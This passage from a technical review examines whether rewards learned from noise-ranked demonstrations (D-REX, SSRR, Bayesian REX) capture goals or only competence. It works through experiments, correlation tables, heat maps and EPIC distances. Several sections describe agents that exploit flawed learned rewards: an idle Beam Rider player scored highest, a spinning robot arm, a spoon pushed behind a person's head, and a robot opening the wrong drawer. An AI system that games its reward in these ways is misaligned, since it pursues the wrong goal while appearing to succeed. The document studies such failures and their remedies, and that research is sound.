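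The SSRR experiments extend this evidence to two more robots, Hopper and Ant, because Chen and colleagues turned off early endings in both training and testing. They trained the final agents with SAC. The percentages compare each score with the average demonstration's score.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 (263%) | 1,619 (149%) |
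| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 (292%) | 1,574 (139%) |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 (341%) | 2,185 (189%) |

The Hopper percentages probably understate the improvement in speed, which is what matters here. Staying healthy contributes at most 1,000 points, so SSRR's hopper earned at least 2,298 for speed, an average of about 2.3 meters per second. If every run received the full 1,000 points for staying healthy, as the bug in older versions of Hopper would imply, the demonstrations earned only about 130 points for speed. SSRR would then have raised the points for speed almost eighteenfold, and D-REX more than fourfold.

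For each of these agents, Chen and colleagues picked the one of five learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward. A reward that mostly captured balance would probably have correlated less well than one that captured speed, so this selection tends to discard the failures that matter most here. The scores show how well the best of five learned rewards can work, but not how often the method finds a good one. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much the final scores varied.

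Even so, a reward for survival can't account for the results. It is still unclear whether the learned rewards encoded the demonstrator's direction and speed or a more general kind of energetic, coordinated movement, because the demonstrator was trying to move forward in all three tasks and good coordination makes these robots faster.

### A robot learns a topspin stroke

Table tennis has a goal that is less closely tied to basic competence. Chen and colleagues used SSRR to teach a seven-joint Sawyer robot arm to return balls with topspin, the forward rotation that makes a ball drop sharply after it crosses the net. A machine fed the balls at a constant speed and angle, and two cameras tracked them.

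A person gave the five demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. The strokes were deliberately mediocre, with balls that barely cleared the net, traveled slowly and had little spin. SSRR then learned a reward from versions of the stroke with increasing disturbances to the joint speeds, and the robot trained on that reward.

| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 122.76 | 107.13 | 161.97 |
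| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 318.99 | 331.04 | 363.57 |
| Learned SSRR reward | 61.83 | 73.73 | 86.26 |

The returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues report a 40% increase in topspin, but the downward acceleration, their measure of spin, rose by only 14%. Gravity contributes to that acceleration whether or not the ball spins, so the part due to spin must have grown by more than 14%. For that part to have grown by 40%, gravity and other constant effects would have to account for about 208 of the 319 units of downward acceleration in the demonstrations.

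SSRR's stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL. The speed and spin figures for SSRR come only from ten successful strokes. Hitting a ball harder and with more spin can make it more likely to miss the table, and figures that leave out the misses don't show this. A fuller comparison would count every attempt and include the demonstrator's success rate, which Chen and colleagues don't give.

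Speed and spin are closer to a specific goal than staying upright is, because a player can hit the ball reliably without much of either. Removing the wobble from the demonstrator's stroke might help an agent return more balls, but there is no obvious reason it would make the shots a third faster. But clean contact with the ball probably improves speed, spin and reliability together. Disturbances to the joints would spoil that contact, so a reward for good timing and an undisturbed swing might produce much of the same improvement.

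The learned reward's ratings raise some doubt. It rated the AIRL strokes well above the demonstrations, although the AIRL strokes did not have significantly more speed or spin and the AIRL policy failed four times out of five. SSRR assigns its highest target to undisturbed runs of a policy learned with a version of AIRL. A network that had learned to recognize undisturbed strokes by such a policy would rate AIRL's strokes highly whether or not they were good table tennis.

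Demonstrations of a different stroke would give a clearer answer. Suppose the person had shown the robot, again somewhat clumsily, a soft return that drops just behind the net, and Chen and colleagues had added the same disturbances. A reward that captured the goal should produce softer and better-placed returns. If the robot still learned to hit the ball faster, the reward would be measuring the quality of the swing.

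## Correlations and heat maps of the learned reward

A trained agent's score is indirect evidence about the learned reward, because it also depends on how well the reinforcement learning worked. Brown and colleagues therefore examined the learned rewards directly, by summing them over each trajectory and comparing this predicted return with the true return. They used the original demonstrations, the clone's noisy runs, and held-out runs by PPO agents that had trained longer on the true reward than the demonstrator had. The held-out runs are the most informative because they test the reward on better behavior than any in the training data.

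The D-REX paper presents the results as scatter plots, without coefficients, and describes the correlation as relatively strong in most tasks. Chen and colleagues calculated the coefficients. A correlation of 1 means that predicted and true returns lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For held-out runs, they trained a SAC agent on the true reward, saved it every 1,000 steps and recorded one run from each saved version. They generated the noisy runs from a behavioral clone, an AIRL policy and a Noisy-AIRL policy, and fitted both methods to the same five datasets of each kind. The table shows the average correlations.

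| Task | Noisy-AIRL data: SSRR | Noisy-AIRL data: D-REX | AIRL data: SSRR | AIRL data: D-REX | Cloned data: SSRR | Cloned data: D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | 0.813 | 0.797 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.615 | 0.335 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

SSRR normally uses Noisy-AIRL data and D-REX normally uses cloned data, so the standard comparison is between the first and last columns. In Hopper, nearly all of the difference comes from the data. Both methods fail with cloned data, but D-REX reaches 0.880 with Noisy-AIRL data. In Ant, the fitting method matters much more, since SSRR reaches 0.970 with Noisy-AIRL data and D-REX reaches only 0.199 with the same data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cloned data in Ant may happen to suit D-REX's ranking loss better.

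### Two sets of figures for D-REX

The introduction to the SSRR paper gives different correlations for D-REX: 0.854 for HalfCheetah, 0.797 for Hopper and 0.621 for Ant. The HalfCheetah figure looks like 0.845 with two digits swapped. The Hopper figure is the result for D-REX with AIRL data, not cloned data. The abstract's figure of about 0.75 for prior work is close to the average of these three, 0.76. The average of the table's figures for cloned data would be 0.48.

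Chen and colleagues also report how often each reward put two trajectories in the right order. SSRR did so for 87.5% of pairs in HalfCheetah, 85.4% in Hopper and 88.0% in Ant, and D-REX for 79.4%, 80.2% and 68.1%. Guessing would get 50%. If predicted and true returns are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.797 gives 79%, and −0.023 gives 49%. D-REX's 80.2% in Hopper therefore probably comes from AIRL data as well.

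A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the trained agent will be bad. The correlations of the five Hopper rewards that D-REX learned from cloned data had a standard deviation of 0.129, so even the highest can't have been above 0.24. If D-REX's final Hopper agent was trained on one of these rewards, it beat the demonstrations using a reward that correlated only weakly with the true return.

### Why a high correlation is weak evidence of a learned goal

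The held-out runs come from agents that trained on the true reward. As such an agent improves, it moves faster, keeps its balance better and wastes less movement, so a reward for any one of these will correlate with the true return. The noisy runs have the same problem, because noise worsens all three together.

Suppose a hopper's goal is speed, and the learned reward gives one point for each step in which the torso is steady. All runs last 1,000 steps. The first five rows of this invented example show one agent at successive stages of training.

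| Agent | Speed (meters per second) | Steady steps |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.2 | 300 |
| Version 2 | 0.6 | 450 |
| Version 3 | 1.1 | 640 |
| Version 4 | 1.7 | 800 |
| Version 5 | 2.3 | 930 |
| Robot that stands still | 0 | 1,000 |

Across the five versions, the correlation between steadiness and speed is 0.99, and the steadiness reward puts every pair in the right order. Adding the motionless robot, which the steadiness reward ranks first, lowers the correlation to 0.39.

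Because Chen and colleagues turned off early endings, run length can't explain their correlations, but steadiness or coordination still could.

### Rankings that reward an idle player

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which uses the same probability formula as T-REX but samples up to 200,000 rewards instead of learning just one. Rewards that explain the ranking better appear more often in the sample. Sampling is fast because a pretrained network reduces each group of four screen images to 64 numbers, and each candidate reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.

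The rankings came from true game scores, not from noise, so the labels were correct. The experimenters tested the result on four agents, A to D, from successive stages of training on the true reward, and on an idle player that never acts. These are the results for Beam Rider, with predicted returns averaged over the sampled rewards:

| Player | Predicted return | Score | Length of game (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
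| A | 17.1 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

Across agents A to D, the correlation between predicted return and score is 0.998. But the correlation between game length and score is 0.997, so a reward for survival alone would have done about as well on this test. Including the idle player lowers the correlation between predicted return and score to −0.13. The idle player earned only about a nineteenth as much predicted reward per step as D, but its game lasted 34 times as long.

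The idle player also had a higher predicted return than all four agents in Breakout and Seaquest. In Seaquest, its predicted return was 2,471.6, compared with 55.8 for D. In Enduro and Space Invaders, where idling didn't prolong the game, it correctly ranked last. Bayesian REX compared whole games, so length could influence the reward directly, whereas D-REX compares snippets and also ranks recordings of idle play last. One such recording was enough to correct the order in Seaquest.

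The spread of the sampled rewards sometimes gave reason not to favor idling. In Beam Rider, the idle player's return at the 5th percentile of the sample was −1,557, far below that of any other player. In Seaquest it was 842.5, so someone judging cautiously, by the 5th percentile, would still have favored idling.

The learned reward gave better results when games were compared over equal lengths. One of the experimenters played Space Invaders in several odd ways, including hiding behind a barrier without shooting. Over full games, hiding had a higher predicted return than shooting aliens in only two columns (83.0 versus 56.2), because it kept the player alive longer. Over the first 600 steps, shooting correctly ranked higher, though only slightly (34.6 versus 32.4).

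The most useful test for separating goals from competence was in Beam Rider, where the experimenter played four games of 1,000 steps:

- a good game, with a score of 1,092 and a predicted return of 12.4
- a poor but honest attempt, with 396 points and a predicted return of 10.7
- a game of moving and firing while trying not to hit anything, with 176 points and a predicted return of 8.4
- a game of seeking out enemy bullets without shooting, with 0 points and a predicted return of 6.6

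The third player was active and survived but mostly avoided the goal, and its game received a lower learned reward than the honest attempt. This is good evidence that a reward learned from a correct ranking can capture something about the goal. Brown and colleagues don't report a similar test for D-REX.

The learned reward was less reliable once an agent had optimized it. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained with Bayesian REX had a predicted return of 68.1 and scored 649 points. An agent trained on the true reward had a predicted return of only 36.7 but scored 2,135 points. A high correlation on ordinary runs is therefore a poor guide to how an agent trained on the learned reward will behave.

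Another experiment in the paper, on 100 small gridworlds, came closer to noise ranking by ranking optimal demonstrations above completely random runs. The resulting policies fell short of the best possible return by an average of 0.051 with 2 demonstrations and 0.034 with 30. Using 30 random runs ranked in their true order instead reduced the shortfall to 0.006. Repeatedly comparing good behavior with random behavior added little information, as one would expect if these comparisons all point in roughly the same direction.

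### Heat maps of the D-REX rewards

Brown and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the screen the learned rewards depended on. They moved a 3-by-3-pixel mask across each of the four images that the network receives at once, and measured how much the predicted reward changed at each position. They then added up the changes for each pixel to make a heat map. For each Atari game, they mapped the observations with the highest and lowest learned reward in 15 held-out runs.

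| Game | Observations with the highest and lowest reward | Most sensitive areas | Likely type of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Highest with many bricks gone, lowest with none gone | Remaining bricks | Goal |
| Space Invaders | Highest with most aliens gone and the barriers intact, lowest at the start | Aliens and barriers | Goal and competence |
| Seaquest | Highest in a safe place, lowest one frame before a shark hits the submarine | Submarine and nearby enemies | Competence |
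| Beam Rider | No specific event described | Player's ship, enemy ships and missiles | Goal and competence |
| Enduro | Highest as the lighting changes between sections of track, lowest as another car pulls ahead | Player's car and speedometer | All three |
| Pong | Lowest as play resumes after the opponent scores | Ball, paddles and artifacts outside the field | Goal and incidental |
| Q\*bert | No specific event described | Stairs | Unclear |

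The last column is an interpretation, and some entries are better supported than others. In Breakout, D-REX's start-time rule could also have taught the network to assign higher rewards to late screens, which have fewer bricks. This explanation is less likely in Space Invaders, because the barriers tend to wear down during a game and the screen with the highest reward had intact barriers.

Seaquest is the clearest case of the learned reward capturing general competence. Avoiding a shark helps with almost any goal in the game, and a submarine with no enemies nearby has nothing to shoot. Brown and colleagues see the low reward before a collision as a shaped reward that gives an agent useful feedback early.

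The goal in Enduro is to overtake other cars, so falling behind one is directly relevant to it. Speed could count as competence or as part of the goal, because overtaking requires driving fast but a fast car doesn't necessarily overtake anyone. The change in lighting at the highest reward is incidental, and the network may have learned to assign it a high reward because of the start-time rule.

The artifacts in Pong are outside the field of play, so they can't help an agent win. The player scores points on Q\*bert's stairs, but the stairs also fill much of the screen, and Brown and colleagues say the map is hard to interpret.

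These maps cover only the two most extreme observations in each game, which may not be typical. They are also poorly suited to detecting features without a fixed location, such as smooth movement over several images. There are no such maps for Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the distinction between smooth control and progress matters most.

### What a heat map can miss

Heat maps of this kind have done poorly when researchers tested them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed explanations of game-playing agents that relied on these maps. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence.

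They then tested several plausible claims by changing the game. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the bricks, as if the agent were aiming for it, but when they moved the gap sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably move with it. In the maze game Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to matter more to the agent, but neither measurements over 1,000 frames nor experiments that moved the enemies showed a substantial effect of distance. These experiments examined policies, not rewards, but the claim that D-REX's Seaquest reward depends most on nearby enemies is of the same kind. A direct test would move the shark and record how the reward changes.

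Rewards pose an additional problem, because very different rewards can lead to the same behavior. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly, which is easier than learning from comparisons. In one gridworld, an agent earned a point for covering a goal block. After mapping how sensitive the learned reward was to each pixel, they suspected that the network had learned to output a point whenever no goal block was visible. They confirmed this by deleting the block, after which the network predicted nearly a full point even though the agent had reached nothing.

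In a world with two goal blocks, this reward was wrong almost everywhere, since one block was always visible. An agent trained on it still did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The reward would fail badly, though, in a world where the agent could remove the goal blocks without reaching them.

Their Seaquest reward depended mainly on the score display. When they removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier, but an agent could still learn from them, scoring 540 compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward under the same conditions. A heat map therefore shows what changes a reward's output, but not whether the change affects what an agent does. Rescaling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter it completely.

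### Newer ways to inspect a reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address this problem by simplifying a reward before displaying it. They replace r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each state. This substitution leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so they can choose the Φ that makes the reward easiest to read, for example by making most of its values close to zero. The method recovered simple rewards that they had deliberately disguised. Rewards learned by AIRL or from preferences stayed noisy even after simplification, and they conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors.

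The method could help explain why the reward in Seaquest falls before a collision. A suitable Φ should remove the drop if it occurs only because the player is about to lose the chance of future points, but some of the drop should remain if the network rewards safety for its own sake.

Another approach is to learn a reward that people can read directly. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) fits a decision tree to preferences and offers evidence that such trees can reveal a misaligned reward.

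Most recent work concerns rewards for language models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *IR³* (2026) break a reward network's internal activity into interpretable features, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes studies that measure how sensitive a reward is to suspected biases. For D-REX, these could include survival, smoothness and time since the start of the game. The difficulty that Atrey and colleagues found remains, however. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared how much each component of two language-model rewards appeared to contribute with how much the reward changed when he intervened on that component. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so the apparent contributions did not predict the causal effects.

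The most promising method for robots may be the one in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), which generates two different continuations from the same state and compares their average rewards. Wehner et al. applied it to an AIRL reward in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A second network trained on these comparisons became better, though not perfect, at predicting the reward of new trajectories. With a D-REX or SSRR hopper, one continuation could move forward with a rocking torso while the other stopped and stood steadily. The first would score higher if the learned reward were for forward speed, and the second if it were for balance.

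## Controlled experiments on noise-generated trajectories with a known reward

When an agent trained on a reward learned from noisy runs performs badly, the cause could be the labels or the trajectories. Tien and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the two. They injected noise to generate worse trajectories, as D-REX does, but used the true reward to label which trajectory in each pair was better, so the labels were always correct.

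The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, an expert trained on the true reward was recorded at six noise levels, from ε = 0 to ε = 1 in steps of 0.2. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 runs. A network learned a reward from these pairs with the same loss as T-REX, and a new agent trained on that reward for a million steps.

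In 1,770 pairs of new runs, the learned rewards were nearly always higher for the better run, but the agents trained on them still did badly. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward | Learned return of first agent | Learned return of second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
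| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the failures came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning. The first agent failed, yet it collected more of the learned reward than the second in every task. If training had gone wrong, it would have collected less.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 0.057 with 780 pairs to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success stayed near zero. In Reacher, success rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

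### The spinning arm and the overshooting spoon

Reacher's true reward penalizes the fingertip's distance from the target and the squared size of the torques, but not joint speed. In the training runs, states with a high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could.

Such a small error can go unnoticed in testing. Suppose the learned reward adds 0.05 at each step for every radian per second of joint speed. If speeds in the training runs differ by at most 5 radians per second, this term changes the reward by at most 0.25 per step, which will rarely affect which of two runs ranks higher. But an arm that spins at 100 radians per second gets 5 points per step from the same term, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

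The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. It failed only when the folded arm was also spinning very fast, which the training runs didn't include. Tien and colleagues don't explain why speed correlated with reward. It may be because the expert swings the arm steadily toward the target, while random torques partly cancel each other out.

The error in Feeding concerned a feature that does matter for the goal. The network received the difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, with its sign, and had to learn that a difference in either direction is bad. Few if any runs took the spoon behind the person's head, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference. In simplified form, the two possible rewards are

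| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance | Minus the signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The first three rows are identical, so no number of comparisons between runs that stay in front of the mouth can distinguish the two rewards. An agent that optimizes the second reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

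The Itch Scratching reward had the same error along another axis. It also put too much weight on the torques of two joints, so the robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

### Lunar Lander and HalfCheetah

Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad, was another clear failure. Test accuracy was 0.943 with the largest dataset, but an agent trained on the learned reward had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for one trained on the true reward. The reward may have been harder to learn because the network didn't receive the previous state. The true reward at each step is mostly the change in a score for position, speed, angle and leg contact since the previous step, so the network had to estimate that change from the current velocities and action. Irrelevant inputs are unlikely to be the main cause of the failure, because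 only one of the network's nine inputs, the lander's angular velocity, was irrelevant.

HalfCheetah was the exception. With 780 pairs, the learned reward still scored a worse agent above a better one. With 7,140, it scored the two agents about equally, and their true returns were fairly close (2,968 and 3,447). With 52,326, it scored the better agent clearly higher. The agent trained on it reached only 1,237, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, because a higher learned return was achievable.

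They attribute the exception to the simplicity of HalfCheetah's reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. The network can nearly recover this reward by putting a positive weight on that input, and the weight remains correct at speeds far above those in the data. The same is largely true of Hopper. D-REX's two MuJoCo tasks were therefore unusually easy tests of whether a learned reward captures the goal, and success on them is weak evidence of success on tasks where the network has to combine several inputs.

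### Comparing two rewards directly

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because the best policies stay the same under positive rescaling and under shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that Jenner and Gleave use. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both. It first replaces each reward R with

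C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are independent random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. Anything that shaping adds to the first term, the other three remove. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

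√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between a reward and the true reward limits how much true return an agent loses by optimizing that reward instead, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that optimal agents make. To show why this condition matters, they built a maze reward that was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on random ones. On a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot more often, the distance was 0.397. An agent trained on this reward had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward.

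*STARC* (2023) criticizes the guarantee for not limiting the loss relative to the total reward an agent could gain. It also proves that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above zero. The distances are therefore more useful for comparing rewards than for measuring safety.

Tien and colleagues computed them on two sets of states, those in the training data and those that agents visited during reinforcement learning.

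| Learned reward | Distance from true reward, training data | Distance from true reward, agents' states |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant inputs missing | 0.684 | 0.699 |

With wrong labels or a larger network, the learned reward was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the agents' states. The larger network's distance of 0.707 means its reward was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward on the agents' states. The differences due to labels are small, since all four distances in that comparison correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. An agent can still do badly under such a reward because it seeks out the states where the reward is too high, even if they are rare.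 When inputs were missing, the distance was already large on the training data, so checking it there would have revealed the problem.

EPIC's maze results also bear on SSRR. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished AIRL rewards had returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions that AIRL's own policies made. Noisy-AIRL is meant to reduce this weakness in SSRR. A reward learned from preferences worked well in the same maze, with a return of −5.6, so high test accuracy doesn't always hide a bad reward.

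### Extra inputs, missing inputs and wrong labels

Tien and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what makes misidentification worse. In Reacher, eight of the network's 13 inputs were distractors, which don't affect the true reward. These were the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's position. (The fingertip's position relative to the target was a separate input.) The agent did worse the more distractors they left in, and much better when they removed them all. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error concerned the difference between spoon and mouth, which is not a distractor.

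Missing information also lowered performance. When the Feeding network couldn't observe what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Its success rate was 0.040, compared with 0.973 when the network received all the relevant information. An agent trained on the true reward reached 0.990 without observing the food, so this information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

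The 0.973 is much higher than the 0.603 in the main Feeding experiment. A larger reward network probably explains the difference, because Tien and colleagues report that one improved results in Feeding with the largest dataset. If so, the data contained enough information to avoid the signed-distance error, but the smaller network did not learn it. A larger network did not reliably help in Reacher.

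Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with more data, a larger network, correct labels, no distractors and all the relevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The inputs were sufficient to determine this, but the network gave each one a nearly constant weight. Performance improved drastically once Tien and colleagues added a single input, "scratched", that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred.

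Label errors could also be very harmful. One simulated rater sometimes chose the worse run when two runs had similar returns, which made between 2.7% and 2.9% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the agents did far worse. In Hopper, T-REX had still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. This tolerance may not extend to harder tasks, because Hopper's reward is simple enough that a model can learn to reward forward speed despite some errors.

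### What carries over to D-REX

In these failures, the networks relied on incidental features, such as joint speed and the torque of a particular joint, or extrapolated a relevant feature in the wrong direction. None of the failures looks like the result of a reward for survival or general competence. A reward for precise control, for example, would not produce an arm that spins wildly.

The labels in the main experiments were correct, so relabeling the same runs could not have fixed the rewards. The runs lacked the behavior that would have exposed the errors, such as fast spinning or a spoon behind the head. Replacing the expert's actions with random ones made reaching and feeding clumsier but did not produce skilled pursuit of the wrong target. Tien and colleagues found that noise injection still did at least as well as recordings from partly trained agents. The Feeding and Itch Scratching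 results also show that part of the problem lay in what the network could learn from its inputs.

Ranking the runs by noise would have provided less information than the true labels did. If the 324 runs were evenly divided among the six noise levels, 8,586 of the pairs, or 16%, compared runs with the same amount of noise. D-REX would have discarded those pairs and mislabeled any others in which the noisier run was better.

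The experiments also differ from D-REX in ways that make direct comparison difficult. They started from an expert, whereas D-REX clones a mediocre demonstrator. Starting from an expert should have made the task easier, because the data included successful runs and the new agent only had to match them. However, the networks received hand-built lists of features and the robot's actions (torques), while D-REX's networks received screen images or simulator states without actions. A network can't directly weight torques that it doesn't receive as inputs. D-REX also compares short snippets and, in MuJoCo, averages three networks, which could cancel out some accidental weights. No published experiment appears to run D-REX itself on these tasks.

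### Later tests

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) created six small gridworld tasks with deliberate false clues. In three of them, the agent must reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In a good run, the agent stops at the goal, so still water predicts success. A network can therefore learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

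Their trajectories came from three stages of an agent's training, not from injected noise. Their remedy, IMPEC, selects the trajectories whose rank would be most informative about the reward and sorts them into one complete ranking, which implies many further comparisons. In a test with 25 training runs per method, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). IMPEC also had a higher average return in all six tasks, but only one difference was significant at the 5% level.

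Bakshi and Bose (2026) used a set-up closer to D-REX's in *Goodhart in the Planner*. They cloned ten demonstrations of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, then recorded 100 runs of the clone with varying amounts of action noise. A simulated teacher labeled pairs of snippets, and its labels matched the true ranking 86% to 88% of the time. They used a planner instead of training a new agent. The planner tries 256 variations of the clone's next 20 actions in the simulator and favors those with a high learned reward.

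With 500 labels, the learned reward ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return among the planner's own options was only 0.07. The clone alone opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, but the planner succeeded in only 11 of 20 when it relied heavily on the learned reward. With 2,000 labels, planning improved on the clone in this task but still did badly in a plate-sliding task. In a window-opening task, planning helped with any number of labels.

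Human labels led to an even worse result. One of the experimenters compared 300 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they expressed a preference. The resulting reward had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs of hard planning. Bakshi and Bose traced much of this to the 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. The planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they left out the 55 close pairs. D-REX's 0.3 rule for MuJoCo may do similar harm because it also leaves out close comparisons.

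In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) test competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which none of the experiments above does. They told a robot to open the middle drawer and trained it with Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores videos of robots. Robometer wasn't learned from a noise ranking, but it makes the kind of errors one would expect from a reward that measures competence. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

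Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Luo and colleagues explain that most of the untrained robot's failures made little progress and scored low, so opening any drawer improved the score. Noisy runs also mostly fail by making little progress. A D-REX reward could therefore rank them correctly and still fail to distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

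### Remedies

If the training runs lack the behavior that a flawed reward encourages, an obvious remedy is to label examples of that behavior. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on runs that the planner had produced with an earlier version of the reward. The planner then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, and in 10 of 10 when it also avoided options on which five learned rewards disagreed. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added ten of the latest agent's runs to the data, labeled the new pairs and continued training, but the agent still performed poorly after 50 rounds.

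Another approach keeps the agent close to the behavior in the data. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a separate network classified the agent's states as unlike the training data. Performance got even worse, because the agent learned to exploit that network as well. Bakshi and Bose instead checked the learned reward on 100 pairs of the planner's own options and limited how strongly the planner could rely on it. On the drawer and plate tasks, this preserved 86% to 94% of the clone's return and prevented all failures. D-REX is meant to improve on the clone, but this method did not. The main version of the check also used the true return to rank the 100 pairs.

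To address the wrong-drawer problem, Luo and colleagues edited the videos so that every object the instruction didn't mention appeared in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer then looked like doing nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record of task completion. The method needs no extra labels, but someone has to specify which object matters.

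Other remedies also bring in information about what matters. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) does this less directly, by adding pairs of equally good examples chosen for their effect on how much the learned preferences depend on irrelevant features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read an instruction and mark the irrelevant inputs, then penalizes the reward network if changing those inputs changes its output. This would address Reacher's distractors but not Feeding's signed distance, which is relevant. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks the person to demonstrate how to handle them.

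People can also explain their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for picking up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training data. When the larger cube was blue, a standard reward learned from images picked the right run 17% of the time. Their method adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the network to base the preference on the part of its internal representation that matches the reason. A reward trained this way on four related tasks picked the right run 96% of the time.

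In a version that used simulator states instead of images, giving reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%. A D-REX user could similarly watch a small share of the ranked pairs and note why the better run was better. For a hopper, "it moves forward faster" would provide information about the goal that a noise level lacks.

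## Comparisons with other ways of producing worse behavior

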